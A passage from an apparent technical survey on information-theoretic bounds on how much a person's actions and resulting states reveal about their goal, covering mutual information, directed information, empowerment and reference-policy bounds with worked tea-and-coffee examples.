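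Varied behaviour does not by itself carry information about a goal. A person who picks one of eight drinks at random, whatever she wants, has 3 bits of marginal entropy and 3 bits of conditional entropy, so her choice reveals nothing about her goal. This is easy to get wrong in practice. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that show a person two ways of doing a task and ask which she prefers. A popular method at the time, volume removal, tried to pick the question that would rule out the most hypotheses on average. The paper proves that the best possible question by this measure is to show the same option twice. Her answer is then as unpredictable as possible, but only because the options are identical. The method had worked in earlier studies because the search for the best question usually got stuck on one that scored lower by this measure but was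 more informative.

They proposed choosing the question with the highest mutual information instead. They interpreted the marginal entropy as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the conditional entropy as the person's own uncertainty about how to answer. A good question has high marginal entropy and low conditional entropy, so the robot can't guess the answer but the person can answer easily. Fifteen people answered questions in two simulated tasks and 12 did so for a real robot arm, and they rated the questions chosen this way as easier. In the simulated tasks, participants also compared the behaviour the robot had learned from each set of questions, and they preferred what it learned from the mutual-information questions.

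Houlsby and colleagues describe a similar failure in *maximum entropy sampling*, which chooses the experiment with the least predictable outcome. This works if every experiment is equally noisy, because the conditional entropy is then constant and doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, it can repeatedly choose the noisiest experiments, which provide little information.

### The running example at four values of β

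In the tea and coffee example, the prior is even and the two goals mirror each other, so the marginal entropy is 1 bit however rational the person is. All the variation comes from the conditional entropy, which is the entropy of a choice between the right tin and the wrong one:

| β | Takes the right tin | Marginal entropy (bits) | Conditional entropy (bits) | Goal information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
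| 0.5 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.840 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.870 |

At low $\beta$, the information grows faster than $\beta$, nearly quadrupling as $\beta$ goes from 0.5 to 1. At higher values the growth slows, since a choice between two tins can't carry more than 1 bit. Even a person who is right 88% of the time reveals less than half a bit, because most of the uncertainty in a choice remains until errors become rare.

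The observer's prior affects only the marginal entropy in this example. For the colleague who already puts the probability of tea at 0.9, the marginal entropy at $\beta=1$ is 0.899 bits. The conditional entropy is still 0.840 bits, because she slips equally often whichever drink she wants. The difference, 0.059 bits, is how much he learns from her reach.

### A second action

For a window of several actions, the *chain rule* adds up what each action reveals to an observer who has already seen the ones before it:

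$$I(R;A_t,\dots,A_{t+K})=\sum_{k=0}^{K} I(R;A_{t+k}\mid A_t,\dots,A_{t+k-1})$$

At $\beta=1$, two reaches carry 0.287 bits rather than 0.320, and the two entropies for the pair show why. The person's slips are independent of each other, so the conditional entropy simply doubles, to 1.680 bits. The marginal entropy does not double. An observer who doesn't know her goal should expect her to take the same tin twice more often than not, because whatever drew her to it the first time is still there:

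| First reach, second reach | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tea, tea | 0.303 |
| Tea, coffee | 0.197 |
| Coffee, tea | 0.197 |
| Coffee, coffee | 0.303 |

These four probabilities have an entropy of 1.967 bits, 0.033 bits below the maximum of 2. The difference is the mutual information between the two reaches, the part of the second that the observer could have predicted from the first. Together, the two reaches carry $1.967-1.680=0.287$ bits, and a third would bring the total to 0.392 bits.

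These are averages, and the value of the third reach depends on the first two. If the person took the tea tin both times, a third reach adds only 0.069 bits. If she took one of each, the observer is back at even odds and a third reach adds the full 0.160 bits. Bıyık and colleagues use this kind of overlap to decide when a robot should stop asking questions. Each question carries a penalty, and the robot stops when no available question is worth its penalty. Their proof compares stopping with asking any fixed number of further questions, and relies on the fact that later answers can only repeat part of what earlier ones revealed.

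Actions overlap in this way only if they are independent once the goal is known. Otherwise, two actions can reveal more together than they do separately. Suppose a diner takes two helpings from a buffet with two equally good dishes. She either likes variety or likes to stick with one dish, and she picks her first helping at random. Each helping on its own carries 0 bits about her preference, because it is equally likely to come from either dish whichever preference she has. The two helpings together carry the full 1 bit because they show whether she switched. Multiplying what one isolated action reveals by the number of actions therefore does not give a valid bound for a window. Each term in the chain rule has to be conditioned on the earlier actions.

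### A ceiling on every method of inference

Chan and colleagues also use mutual information as a limit on how far any observer can lower its log loss, the average surprise on learning the true goal. Suppose that an inference method of any kind looks at the actions $a$ and assigns a probability $q(r\mid a)$ to each goal. Its average log loss is

$$H(R\mid A)+\sum_a P(a)\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

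The KL divergence is never negative, so no method can have a log loss below $H(R\mid A)$, and only exact Bayesian inference with the correct model achieves it. An observer that ignores the actions and keeps its prior has a log loss of $H(R)$. Watching the actions can therefore reduce log loss by at most $H(R) - H(R\mid A)$, which is the goal information.

An observer can easily fall short of this ceiling. If the person has $\beta=1$ and the observer assumes $\beta=2$, the observer interprets the direction of the evidence correctly but gives it too much weight. Its average gain is 0.041 bits out of a possible 0.160. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the inequality in the other direction, taking a particular decoder's gain over the prior as a *lower* bound on the mutual information. This is useful when the exact posterior is unavailable.

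Methods that choose what to ask a person to demonstrate use the same equality. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that minimizing the remaining entropy, maximizing the expected log probability of the true reward and maximizing the mutual information are the same objective.

### Do more rational people reveal more?

In the table of $\beta$ values, the information rises with every increase in $\beta$ because each goal in the example has its own best action. When several goals share a best action, a perfectly rational person does the same thing for all of them, so the action doesn't distinguish between those goals.

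Chan and colleagues prove that a rational person's actions can reveal nothing about their goal. Suppose one particular action always earns a reward of $\theta$, a positive whole number that the observer wants to learn, and every other action earns nothing. A rational person always takes the rewarding action, whatever $\theta$ is, and so reveals 0 bits. An irrational person could instead follow a different policy for each value of $\theta$. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 deterministic policies, so her policy can reveal up to 10 bits. She would be very bad at earning reward, and Chan and colleagues accept that this kind of irrationality is contrived.

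They therefore prove a second result for Boltzmann-rational people. In a single state, a person chooses between two actions, worth $\theta$ and 0. The probability of taking the better action is $1/(1+e^{-\beta\theta})$, which is different for every $\theta$, so knowing this probability exactly is enough to work out $\theta$. If there are $N$ equally likely values of $\theta$, the noisy person's policy therefore carries $\log_2 N$ bits, while a perfectly rational person's policy still carries none. Since $N$ has no upper limit, noisy behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than optimal behaviour.

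This result concerns the *whole policy*, but an assistant sees only actions drawn from it, and an action can carry much less information about $\theta$ than the policy does. If $\theta$ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 and $\beta=1$, the policy carries 2 bits but one action carries only 0.067. With a thousand possible values, the policy carries almost 10 bits and one action less than 0.006, because for nearly all values the person almost never makes a mistake. The proof shows that watching for long enough would reveal $\theta$, but it gives no reason to expect a few actions to reveal much.

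Whether rationality helps therefore depends on what the observer wants to know. In the earlier case of a person who prefers tea either slightly or strongly, one choice reveals 0.035 bits about the strength of her preference at $\beta=0.5$, 0.072 at $\beta=1$, 0.055 at $\beta=2$ and 0.009 at $\beta=4$. The value at $\beta=0.5$ is low because a very noisy person's choices hardly depend on her preference. Which drink she wants, however, becomes clearer with every increase in $\beta$.

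If the best behaviour is the same under every goal, an assistant can copy it without knowing the goal, but Chan and colleagues argue that this works only as long as the situation stays the same. They construct a world in which the rational person's behaviour again reveals nothing about $\theta$, and then change what the actions lead to so that the best choice depends on the exact value of $\theta$. An assistant that had learned only to copy her would then not know what to do, unlike one that had learned $\theta$.

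### Evidence from experiments

Chan and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated settings. In the small random worlds described earlier, they gave the observer 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour. The advantage of biased people over rational ones grew with the amount of data. With 30 steps, the most informative person was an optimist, who overestimates the chance of good outcomes. A person who underestimates her control, treating all possible results of an action as almost equally likely, came second, and a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=10$ came third.

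In the second setting, a person walks on a five-by-five grid of ice with a hole and two rewards. When the larger reward is worth 4 and the smaller one is worth either 0 or 1, a rational walker always takes the longer route to the larger one. A short-sighted walker, who plans only five steps ahead, goes for the smaller reward when it is worth 1. An observer can therefore learn about the smaller reward from the short-sighted walker's route, but not from the rational walker's.

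The third setting was the driving simulation, in which the observer had to work out how much a driver cares about keeping to a target speed. There were four equally likely answers, so the prior uncertainty was 2 bits. The researchers varied how far ahead the driver plans:

| Planning horizon (time steps) | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.01 |

These numbers arise because the short-sighted drivers either merged between the other cars or, if they cared enough about speed, left the road to overtake. A behaviour that separates the four answers into two and two carries 1 bit, and one that separates them into one and three carries 0.81 bits. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in every case. The simulated drivers do not act at random, so the researchers had to invent a noise model before they could apply Bayes' rule, and the exact figures depend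 on that model. But a different inference algorithm gave the same ranking. The reward weights it recovered had cosine similarities with the true weights of 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350, where 1 means a perfect match in direction.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random situations, none designed to hide a person's goal. Each had five possible goals and eight actions, and a rational person always took the action most likely to achieve her goal. In 33.1% of the situations, at least two goals shared a best action. These shared actions left an observer with an average of only 0.138 of the original 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, so seeing the person's action would remove about 94% of it. The goals in this simulation were unusually easy to tell apart because each was a different outcome. The driving task is at the other extreme, since its four goals were four strengths of the same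 preference.

Uncertainty, like mistakes, can separate people with similar goals. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw (2021) proved that the preferences of people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. For example, everybody takes an umbrella when it is certain to rain, but at a 30% chance of rain the choice depends on how much a person minds getting wet. A rational person can therefore reveal the strength of her preference without making a mistake. Laidlaw's method also identifies the preferences of people who decide suboptimally.

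Some evidence from experiments with people suggests that the most direct behaviour isn't the most informative. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; experiments from about 2016) compared participants who simply did a task with participants who knew that somebody would learn from watching them. In one experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or dangerous. Those only doing the task took efficient routes and revisited squares 0.10 times on average, while those showing it walked over more of the safe colours and revisited squares 1.38 times. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards, which made no allowance for teaching, recovered the true rewards better from the showing group.

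The experiment shows that when many routes are equally good, people can raise the goal information considerably by choosing among them with an observer in mind. Steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points. The experiment does not test Chan and colleagues' claim, because the showing group were communicating on purpose and were not biased.

### People who are still learning

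All these calculations assume that the person's policy stays the same. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, dropped this assumption by simulating people who are still learning what their actions lead to or what they enjoy. They found that a change in behaviour can itself be informative.

Their simplest example involves apples and bananas, but a drinks machine shows the same thing. It has two buttons, and each gives tea or coffee at random. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices carry 0 bits about what she wants. A newcomer who doesn't know this presses a button at random and gets tea. At $\beta=1$, she presses the same button again with probability 0.731 if she likes the tea (a value of 1) and 0.269 if she doesn't (a value of −1). Her second press therefore carries 0.160 bits, the same as reaching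 for a tin, even though the buttons have no effect on which drink she gets.

The observer must know which drink came out first. Otherwise, a repeated press could equally well mean that she got tea and likes it or that she got coffee and likes it, and the two presses together carry 0 bits. As with the waiter's offer in the earlier example, the information is in how the person responds to an event.

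A learner's first press carries no information about her goal in this model, because she starts with the same expectations whatever her goal is. Over two presses, a person who already knows the machine reveals more than a learner if the buttons are reliable. Giles and Chan found that the learner reveals more only when actions weakly influence outcomes. Similarly, in a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, the learner could be more informative at $\beta=2$, but the experienced person was more informative at $\beta=10$.

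They also built a world in which four different reward functions lead to exactly the same Boltzmann policy, so an observer could never learn which one an experienced person has by watching her. When the observer watched a learner with $\beta=5$ for 500 attempts, the probability it assigned to the true reward function approached 1.

Their results in randomly generated worlds illustrate the chain rule. Each attempt by a learner carried less information than an attempt by an experienced person, but over 200 attempts the learner revealed more in total. The experienced person shows the same best course of action each time, so her later attempts mostly repeat her earlier ones. The learner reacts to what she has just experienced, including outcomes that an experienced person would have avoided, so her attempts overlap less. In these worlds, a higher $\beta$ also generally meant less information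 in total, although each attempt was more informative on its own.

All of this requires the observer to know that the person is learning. In the grid, the observer's prior gave the true reward function a probability of 4%. When the observer mistook a learner for an experienced person, or the reverse, that probability was barely above 4% after 181 attempts. The observer did much better when it knew that the person was learning but was wrong about how. For one type of learner, it gave the true reward function at least 20% under most of the settings it might have assumed. As in the work on biases, these people were simulated, and Giles and Chan leave open whether their model of learning fits real people.

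The observer that wrongly assumed the person was experienced did worst in the earliest attempts, when the learner's behaviour differed most from its model's predictions. Giles and Chan see this as justifying the common practice of letting people try a task before recording them. Leaving out the first attempts does protect an observer with the wrong model, but it also discards the period when a better model could have learned from changes in the person's behaviour.

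## Bounds from counting and from the path the information takes

Some upper bounds on goal information need almost no knowledge of the person. The mutual information between two variables can't exceed the entropy of either, and it reaches the smaller entropy only when one variable is a function of the other, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* prove. An observer therefore can't learn more than the entropy of the goal, which is at most $\log_2 N$ bits for $N$ candidates. It also can't learn more than the entropy of the actions, which is at most

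$$(K+1)\,\log_2 |\mathcal A|$$

for $K+1$ actions with $|\mathcal A|$ options each. The entropy of the behaviour classes, which count goals with identical behaviour as one, is another ceiling and is never larger than the entropy of the goals.

A cupboard holds four tins, one each of tea, coffee, cocoa and chicory. The observer considers eight goals equally likely. Four are ways of having tea (with or without milk, with or without sugar), two are coffee with or without milk, and two are cocoa with or without cream. None involves chicory. The window covers only the person's reaches for a tin, so there are three behaviour classes (tea, coffee and cocoa), with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

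| Ceiling | One reach (bits) | Two reaches (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the goal | 3 | 3 |
| Entropy of the behaviour classes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of possible action sequences | 2 | 4 |

The behaviour classes give the lowest ceiling in both columns. The mutual information equals this ceiling for a person who never slips, because her first reach identifies her class, but it is far lower for an absent-minded person. If the matching tin is worth 1, the others are worth 0 and $\beta=1$, she takes the right tin 47.5% of the time and one reach carries 0.137 bits, so the ceiling is about eleven times the true value.

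Counting the possible actions gives the tightest upper bound when the window is short and the options are few. One nod or shake of the head carries at most 1 bit, however many goals there are. The bound also sets a minimum number of actions for identifying the goal with certainty. To identify one of 1,024 equally likely folders, an assistant needs at least ten yes-or-no answers, or five choices among four options. But the bound grows with every action and soon stops being useful. On a keyboard with 30 keys, each keystroke adds 4.9 bits, so by the third keystroke the bound exceeds the 10 bits needed to identify the folder.

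Counting actions requires knowing only which actions the person can take. Calculating the entropy of the goal requires a prior over goals, and calculating the entropy of the behaviour classes also requires knowing which goals would make her act the same way, though not how she would act.

These upper bounds also hold for an assistant that sees the states between the actions. Each state depends on the person's goal only through her actions, so once the assistant has seen an action, the state that follows adds no information about her goal. The assistant therefore learns about the goal only from her actions, and each choice among $|\mathcal A|$ options carries at most $\log_2|\mathcal A|$ bits.

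### The data-processing inequality

Behaviour classes provide a ceiling because the goal affects the actions only through the class. The general theorem is the *data-processing inequality*. Suppose $X$ affects $W$ only through $Y$, so that somebody who already knows $Y$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $W$. In that case $Y$ *screens off* $X$ from $W$, and

$$I(X;W)\le I(X;Y)$$

The proof takes the information that $Y$ and $W$ together give about $X$, and splits it by the chain rule in two different orders:

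$$I(X;Y)+I(X;W\mid Y)=I(X;W)+I(X;Y\mid W)$$

$X$ and $W$ are independent given $Y$, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so $I(X;W)$ is at most $I(X;Y)$.

For example, suppose an assistant watches the tea-or-coffee person through a camera that mistakes one tin for the other 10% of the time. At $\beta=1$ her reach carries 0.160 bits about her goal, so the picture can't carry more than that. It carries 0.101 bits, and no software that works only from the picture can recover the rest.

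If we know how noisy the last step is, a *strong* data-processing inequality gives a lower ceiling. When noise flips a two-valued signal with probability $\delta$, at most a fraction $(1-2\delta)^2$ of the information gets through, according to the same MIT OpenCourseWare notes. For the camera, this fraction is 0.64, which lowers the ceiling from 0.160 to 0.102 bits. The fraction depends only on the camera, so it is the same for every person in front of it.

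### When the person reacts to what happens

By the same theorem, goal revelation (the information that the sequence of states gives about the goal) cannot exceed the goal information in the actions if the actions screen off the goal from the states. This condition holds if the person fixes all her actions in advance, or if the window contains a single action and the state that follows it. Both the condition and the bound can fail if she reacts to events during the window.

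Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a counterexample to the screening-off assumption. The states are pure noise that the person can't influence, and her only action reports whether the first state matches her goal. Suppose the first state is a coin flip, and she is equally likely to want heads or tails. The coin alone carries 0 bits about her goal. But if she reports a match and the coin shows heads, she must have wanted heads, so the coin carries 1 bit once the observer knows her report. Her goal and the coin start out independent, but her action depends on both, so they become dependent once the observer knows the action.

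In the counterexample, the theorem's premise fails but its conclusion still holds, because the states reveal nothing. The conclusion can fail only if the states also respond to the person. This happens in the earlier waiter example, where the offer and the drink reveal 1 bit about the customer's goal but her nod or shake alone reveals 0 bits. A bound on what the states reveal therefore needs a measure that accounts for the order of events.

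### Directed information

Engineers met the same problem in communication channels with feedback, where the sender sees the channel's output and adjusts what to send next. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) recounts that James Massey argued in 1990 that the standard textbook model of a channel could not represent feedback. He introduced *directed information*, building on earlier work by Hans Marko on two-way communication. In the assistance setting, the person is the sender, her goal is the message, her actions are the signals she sends, and the states are the channel's output.

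Number the actions in the window from 1 to $n$, where $n=K+1$, and let $S_i$ be the state that follows action $A_i$. The history is fixed and left out of the notation. With $\xi$ for the whole sequence of states, the directed information from actions to states is

$$I(A\to\xi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_i;\,S_i\mid S_1,\dots,S_{i-1})$$

The chain rule for ordinary mutual information looks almost the same:

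$$I(A;\xi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_i\mid S_1,\dots,S_{i-1})$$

Ordinary mutual information compares each state with all the actions, including later ones, which can't have caused the state but may be reactions to it. Directed information compares each state only with the actions up to that point.

*Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between mutual and directed information with a sequence of coin flips and a second sequence that copies it one step later. In a similar example, a radio plays nine random notes, each high or low, and a person hums each note after hearing it. The mutual information between the notes and the humming is 9 bits. The directed information from the radio to the humming is also 9 bits, but from the humming to the radio it is 0, because no note depends on what she hummed before. The directed information in the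 two directions always adds up to the mutual information, provided that one direction counts only influence from earlier steps, so that nothing is counted twice. Massey called this a conservation law.

Directed information is therefore never larger than mutual information. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), which applies directed information to agents and their environments, notes that the two are equal when information flows in only one direction. Either measure can be used for a person who ignores the states and follows a fixed plan.

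In the waiter example, the customer has done nothing before the offer, so the first term of the sum is 0. Once we know the offer, we can tell from the drink whether she nodded, so the second term is 1 bit. The sum is therefore 1 bit, which equals the goal revelation. The goal information in her actions was 0, so it could not be an upper bound on the goal revelation.

### From revelation to empowerment

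Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information to prove a chain of bounds. They assume that the goal can affect the next state only through the person's actions, which is true when the robot has no access to the goal:

$$I(R;\,S_i\mid A_1,\dots,A_i,S_1,\dots,S_{i-1})=0$$

Now consider what the goal and the actions so far tell an observer about the next state. As in the proof of the data-processing inequality, we can split this information in two orders. If we take the actions first, the goal adds nothing. If we take the goal first, the actions may still add something. With $A_{1:i}$ as shorthand for $A_1,\dots,A_i$, and similarly for the states, this gives

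$$I(A_{1:i};S_i\mid S_{1:i-1})=I(R;S_i\mid S_{1:i-1})+I(A_{1:i};S_i\mid R,S_{1:i-1})$$

The next step is to add up these equations over the whole window. The left-hand sides sum to the directed information. The first terms on the right sum to goal revelation, by the ordinary chain rule. The result is

$$I(A\to\xi)=I(R;\xi)+I(A\to\xi\mid R)$$

The last term can't be negative, so revelation is at most the directed information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the last term *goal-blind influence*. It measures how much the world varies because of differences in the person's actions that her goal doesn't explain. Suppose the tea-or-coffee person reaches for a tin at $\beta=1$ and the state records which tin she took. The directed information is 1 bit, made up of 0.160 bits of revelation and 0.840 bits of goal-blind influence from her slips. If she never slipped, all the directed information would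 be revelation.

Directed information still depends on how the person behaves. Her *empowerment* removes that dependence by taking the largest value that any way of behaving could produce. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the final state. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable final states she can reach. One of the paper's illustrations has four doors, but one is too small for the person and two of the others lead to the same place. She can reach only two different places through them, so her empowerment is 1 bit rather than the 2 bits that four separate destinations would give.

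Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a broader version of empowerment. It is the largest possible directed information from the actions to the whole sequence of states, and the maximum covers people who react to the states as well as people who follow a fixed plan. The person's real behaviour is one of the options in this maximum, so its directed information can't be higher. (An observer who doesn't know her goal can use her earlier actions to predict her later ones. The maximum therefore has to include behaviour that depends on past actions, even if a person with a known goal would respond only to the current state.) The full chain is

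$$\underbrace{I(R;\xi)}_{\text{revelation}}\;\le\; I(A\to\xi)\;\le\;\underbrace{\max I(A\to\xi)}_{\text{empowerment}}\;\le\; n\log_2|\mathcal A|$$

The last inequality is the counting ceiling again, since $n=K+1$.

*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) proves that, in a deterministic environment, the narrower definition of empowerment, with a fixed plan and only the final state, limits what the final state reveals about the goal. The waiter example shows how this bound can fail when chance is involved. If the customer decides whether to nod or shake her head before hearing the offer, she has no influence on which drink arrives, so her empowerment in the narrower sense is 0 bits. If she listens first, she always gets the drink she wants, and that drink reveals 1 bit about her goal.

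Even in a deterministic world, the person may be unable to reach the upper bound. The same paper gives a case with two actions that lead to two different states, so empowerment is 1 bit. With three equally likely goals, the most informative behaviour is to go to one state for two of the goals and to the other state for the third, which reveals only 0.918 bits.

The chain limits only what the states reveal about the person's goal, so the goal information in her actions can exceed her empowerment. If a drinks machine has no power, for example, she has 0 bits of empowerment over it, but her button press still carries 1 bit about her goal. Adding a record of every action to the state would extend the bound to her actions, but it would also raise her empowerment to exactly $n\log_2|\mathcal A|$, because each possible sequence of actions would produce a different record. For an assistant that sees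 the person's actions, empowerment therefore gives no tighter bound than counting the possible action sequences.

### A board of useless switches

Empowerment can be very loose even as a limit on what the states reveal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this by extending the example of a person who wants to enter one of four rooms. She now also has a board with seven switches that have nothing to do with any of her goals. At each of three time steps, she can try a door, flip a switch or wait. The robot's policy is either to keep the doors shut and let the switches work, or to open the doors and freeze the switches.

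If the switches work, she can change the world in seven ways at each step or leave it as it is. That makes $8^3=512$ possible sequences of states, so her empowerment is 9 bits. If the doors work, she can enter one of the four rooms at any of the three steps and then stays there, or she can enter none. That makes only 13 possible sequences, so her empowerment is 3.70 bits.

| Robot's policy | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Does she reach her room? |
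|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors shut | 9 | 0 | Never |
| Doors open, switches frozen | 3.70 | 2 | Always |

She wants to enter a room, so she tries its door and ignores the switches. If the doors are shut, nothing changes, and the states are the same whatever her goal. If they are open, she enters the right room at the first step, and the states carry all 2 bits of information about her goal. The policy that keeps the doors shut has the higher empowerment, even though the states then carry no information about her goal and she gets nothing she wants. The empowerment bound holds under both policies, but the entropy of the goal, 2 bits, is a tighter bound. Adding switches and steps widens the gap between empowerment and the information in the states without limit. With 63 switches and ten steps, empowerment is 60 bits, and the states still carry 0 bits about her goal.

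The zero depends on what she does and on what the observer can see. She could use the switches to signal which room she wants, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge, and the states would then reveal up to 2 bits. An observer who sees which door she tries learns her goal anyway. The 9 bits, however, do not depend on letting her react to the states. This world is deterministic, so she could produce any of the 512 sequences with a fixed plan.

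Empowerment is most useful as an upper bound when it is low. If the robot shut the doors and froze the switches, empowerment would be 0 bits. An observer could then learn nothing about her goal from the states, whatever she did and however many goals were on the list.

### Fifty thousand random situations

The switchboard is an extreme example, designed to separate the bounds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also calculated the bounds in their simulation of 50,000 random situations (50 states in each of 1,000 environments) to see how close they are in worlds not designed this way. Each situation has five possible goals, eight actions and a perfectly rational person who acts once. Each action leads to one of the five goal outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities.

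The averages below include a *certified floor*, a lower bound on revelation computed from the person's chances of achieving each goal. The first two rows are the counting ceilings for this set-up.

| Quantity | Average (bits) |
|---|---|
| Number of possible actions | 3.000 |
| Entropy of the goal | 2.322 |
| Empowerment | 0.585 |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 |
| Certified floor | 0.274 |

In these worlds, empowerment is a much tighter upper bound than counting. Revelation is 85% of empowerment on average, but only 21% of the entropy of the goal. Most actions can lead to several outcomes, and empowerment accounts for this noise, while counting does not. Of the 2.322 bits of uncertainty about the goal, 1.687 remain because of ambiguity and 0.138 because of aliasing. Aliasing is 0.4 bits when exactly one pair of goals shares a best action, and zero when no goals share one.

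An observer who saw the action instead of the outcome would learn 2.18 bits, nearly four times the average empowerment. The distinction between actions and states therefore matters in ordinary random worlds as well as for machines without power.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked whether the measures rank states similarly. They ranked the 50 states in each environment by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of states in the same order and 0 when they put half the pairs in the same order. The average $\tau$ was 0.751 between empowerment and revelation, which means about 88% of pairs were in the same order. It was 0.619 between revelation and the certified floor, and 0.581 between empowerment and the floor.

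The measures agreed less often on the single best state. Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so these rates are far above chance, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare them to a coin flip. The disagreements were mostly small. On average, the state with the highest revelation was at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment, and the state with the highest floor was at the 96.4th percentile for revelation.

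The average agreement between empowerment and revelation, measured by $\tau$, fell from 0.863 with three goals and four actions to 0.700 with eight goals and twelve actions. Agreement was higher when each action tended to have one dominant outcome than when the outcomes were more evenly spread.

The quantities were in the same order in all 50,000 states, as the proof requires. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, carried out the derivations and wrote the code, which they have released. A reader can check the chain of inequalities by hand, but the simulation's figures depend on the code.

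They also warn that the construction favours agreement. Every outcome is a possible goal, so these worlds contain nothing like the useless switches. Each outcome also satisfies the goal it belongs to, so there is no equivalent of a drinks machine with crossed wires. Adding either feature could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The person's perfect consistency also favours agreement, because it makes goal-blind influence zero. If she sometimes slipped, revelation could fall while empowerment stayed the same. She acts only once and so never reacts to a state, which makes directed information equal to ordinary mutual information throughout. The simulation therefore does not show how loose the bounds become over longer windows with feedback.

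## Bounds from comparison with a reference policy

Counting and empowerment limit what a person could reveal, however she behaves. A tighter bound has to use her actual policy. One way to do this starts from the definition of goal information and groups the terms by goal:

$$I(R;A)=\sum_r P(r)\sum_a P(a\mid r)\,\log\frac{P(a\mid r)}{P(a)}=\sum_r P(r)\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,P(\cdot)\big)$$

As before, $A$ is the whole window and the history is fixed. The inner sum is the KL divergence of the policy for goal $r$ from the *goal-averaged policy* $P(a)=\sum_r P(r)P(a\mid r)$, the distribution over actions that an observer who doesn't know the goal should expect. Goal information is the average of these divergences over the goals. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* calls the goal-averaged policy the "base policy" and interprets it as the agent's habit when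 the agent doesn't know its goal.

Suppose an observer thinks a person wants tea with probability 0.9 and coffee with probability 0.1, and the person takes the matching tin 90% of the time. Averaged over the two goals, she takes the tea tin with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. Her policy diverges from this average policy by 0.036 bits when she wants tea and by 1.786 bits when she wants coffee. Weighted by the prior, the average divergence is 0.211 bits. About 85% of this comes from the less likely case, in which she wants coffee.

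### Any other reference policy

The goal-averaged policy can be hard to calculate, because it combines the policies for every goal on the list. Suppose we replace it with some other policy $q$ that also ignores the goal. The logarithm splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid r)}{q(a)}=\log\frac{P(a\mid r)}{P(a)}+\log\frac{P(a)}{q(a)}$$

Averaging over goals and actions gives

$$\sum_r P(r)\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,q\big)=I(R;A)+D\big(P(\cdot)\,\|\,q\big)$$

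The last term can't be negative, so every *reference policy* $q$ gives an upper bound on goal information. The excess is exactly the divergence of the goal-averaged policy from the reference. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, trace this bound to work by Barber and Agakov from 2003. A poor choice of reference makes the bound loose but never makes it wrong:

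| Reference policy | Chance of taking the tea tin | Bound (bits) | Excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-averaged policy | 0.82 | 0.211 | 0 |
| A rough guess at it | 0.80 | 0.213 | 0.002 |
| Her policy when she wants tea | 0.90 | 0.254 | 0.043 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| Her policy when she wants coffee | 0.10 | 2.282 | 2.071 |

With a uniform reference, the bound is $\log_2|\mathcal A|-H(A\mid R)$, which here is $1-0.469=0.531$ bits. It keeps the exact conditional entropy and replaces the marginal entropy with its maximum. The bound is poor in this example because the entropy of the goal is only 0.469 bits. The bound in the last row is even worse, because a choice between two tins can carry at most 1 bit. The bound is infinite if the reference gives zero probability to an action the person might take.

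The uniform reference has the advantage here of giving the same bound under any prior. Her policy diverges from it by 0.531 bits whichever drink she wants, so the average is always 0.531 bits. More generally, the largest divergence from a reference across her possible goals is an upper bound on the mutual information for every observer, whatever their prior. The uniform bound in this example is exact for an observer who starts at even odds.

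For a window of several actions, the divergence adds up step by step. Let $x_k$ stand for everything that has happened before the $k$-th action, including the states. The bound is then

$$\sum_r P(r)\sum_k \mathbb E_r\Big[D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_k,r)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_k)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb E_r$ averages over what happens when the person has goal $r$. The probabilities of the world's and the assistant's responses cancel, provided that those responses depend on the goal only through her actions. The sum therefore limits what an observer can learn from the actions *and* the states together. For the customer who nods or shakes her head at the waiter's offer, a uniform reference gives 1 bit, which is what somebody who also hears the offer would learn.

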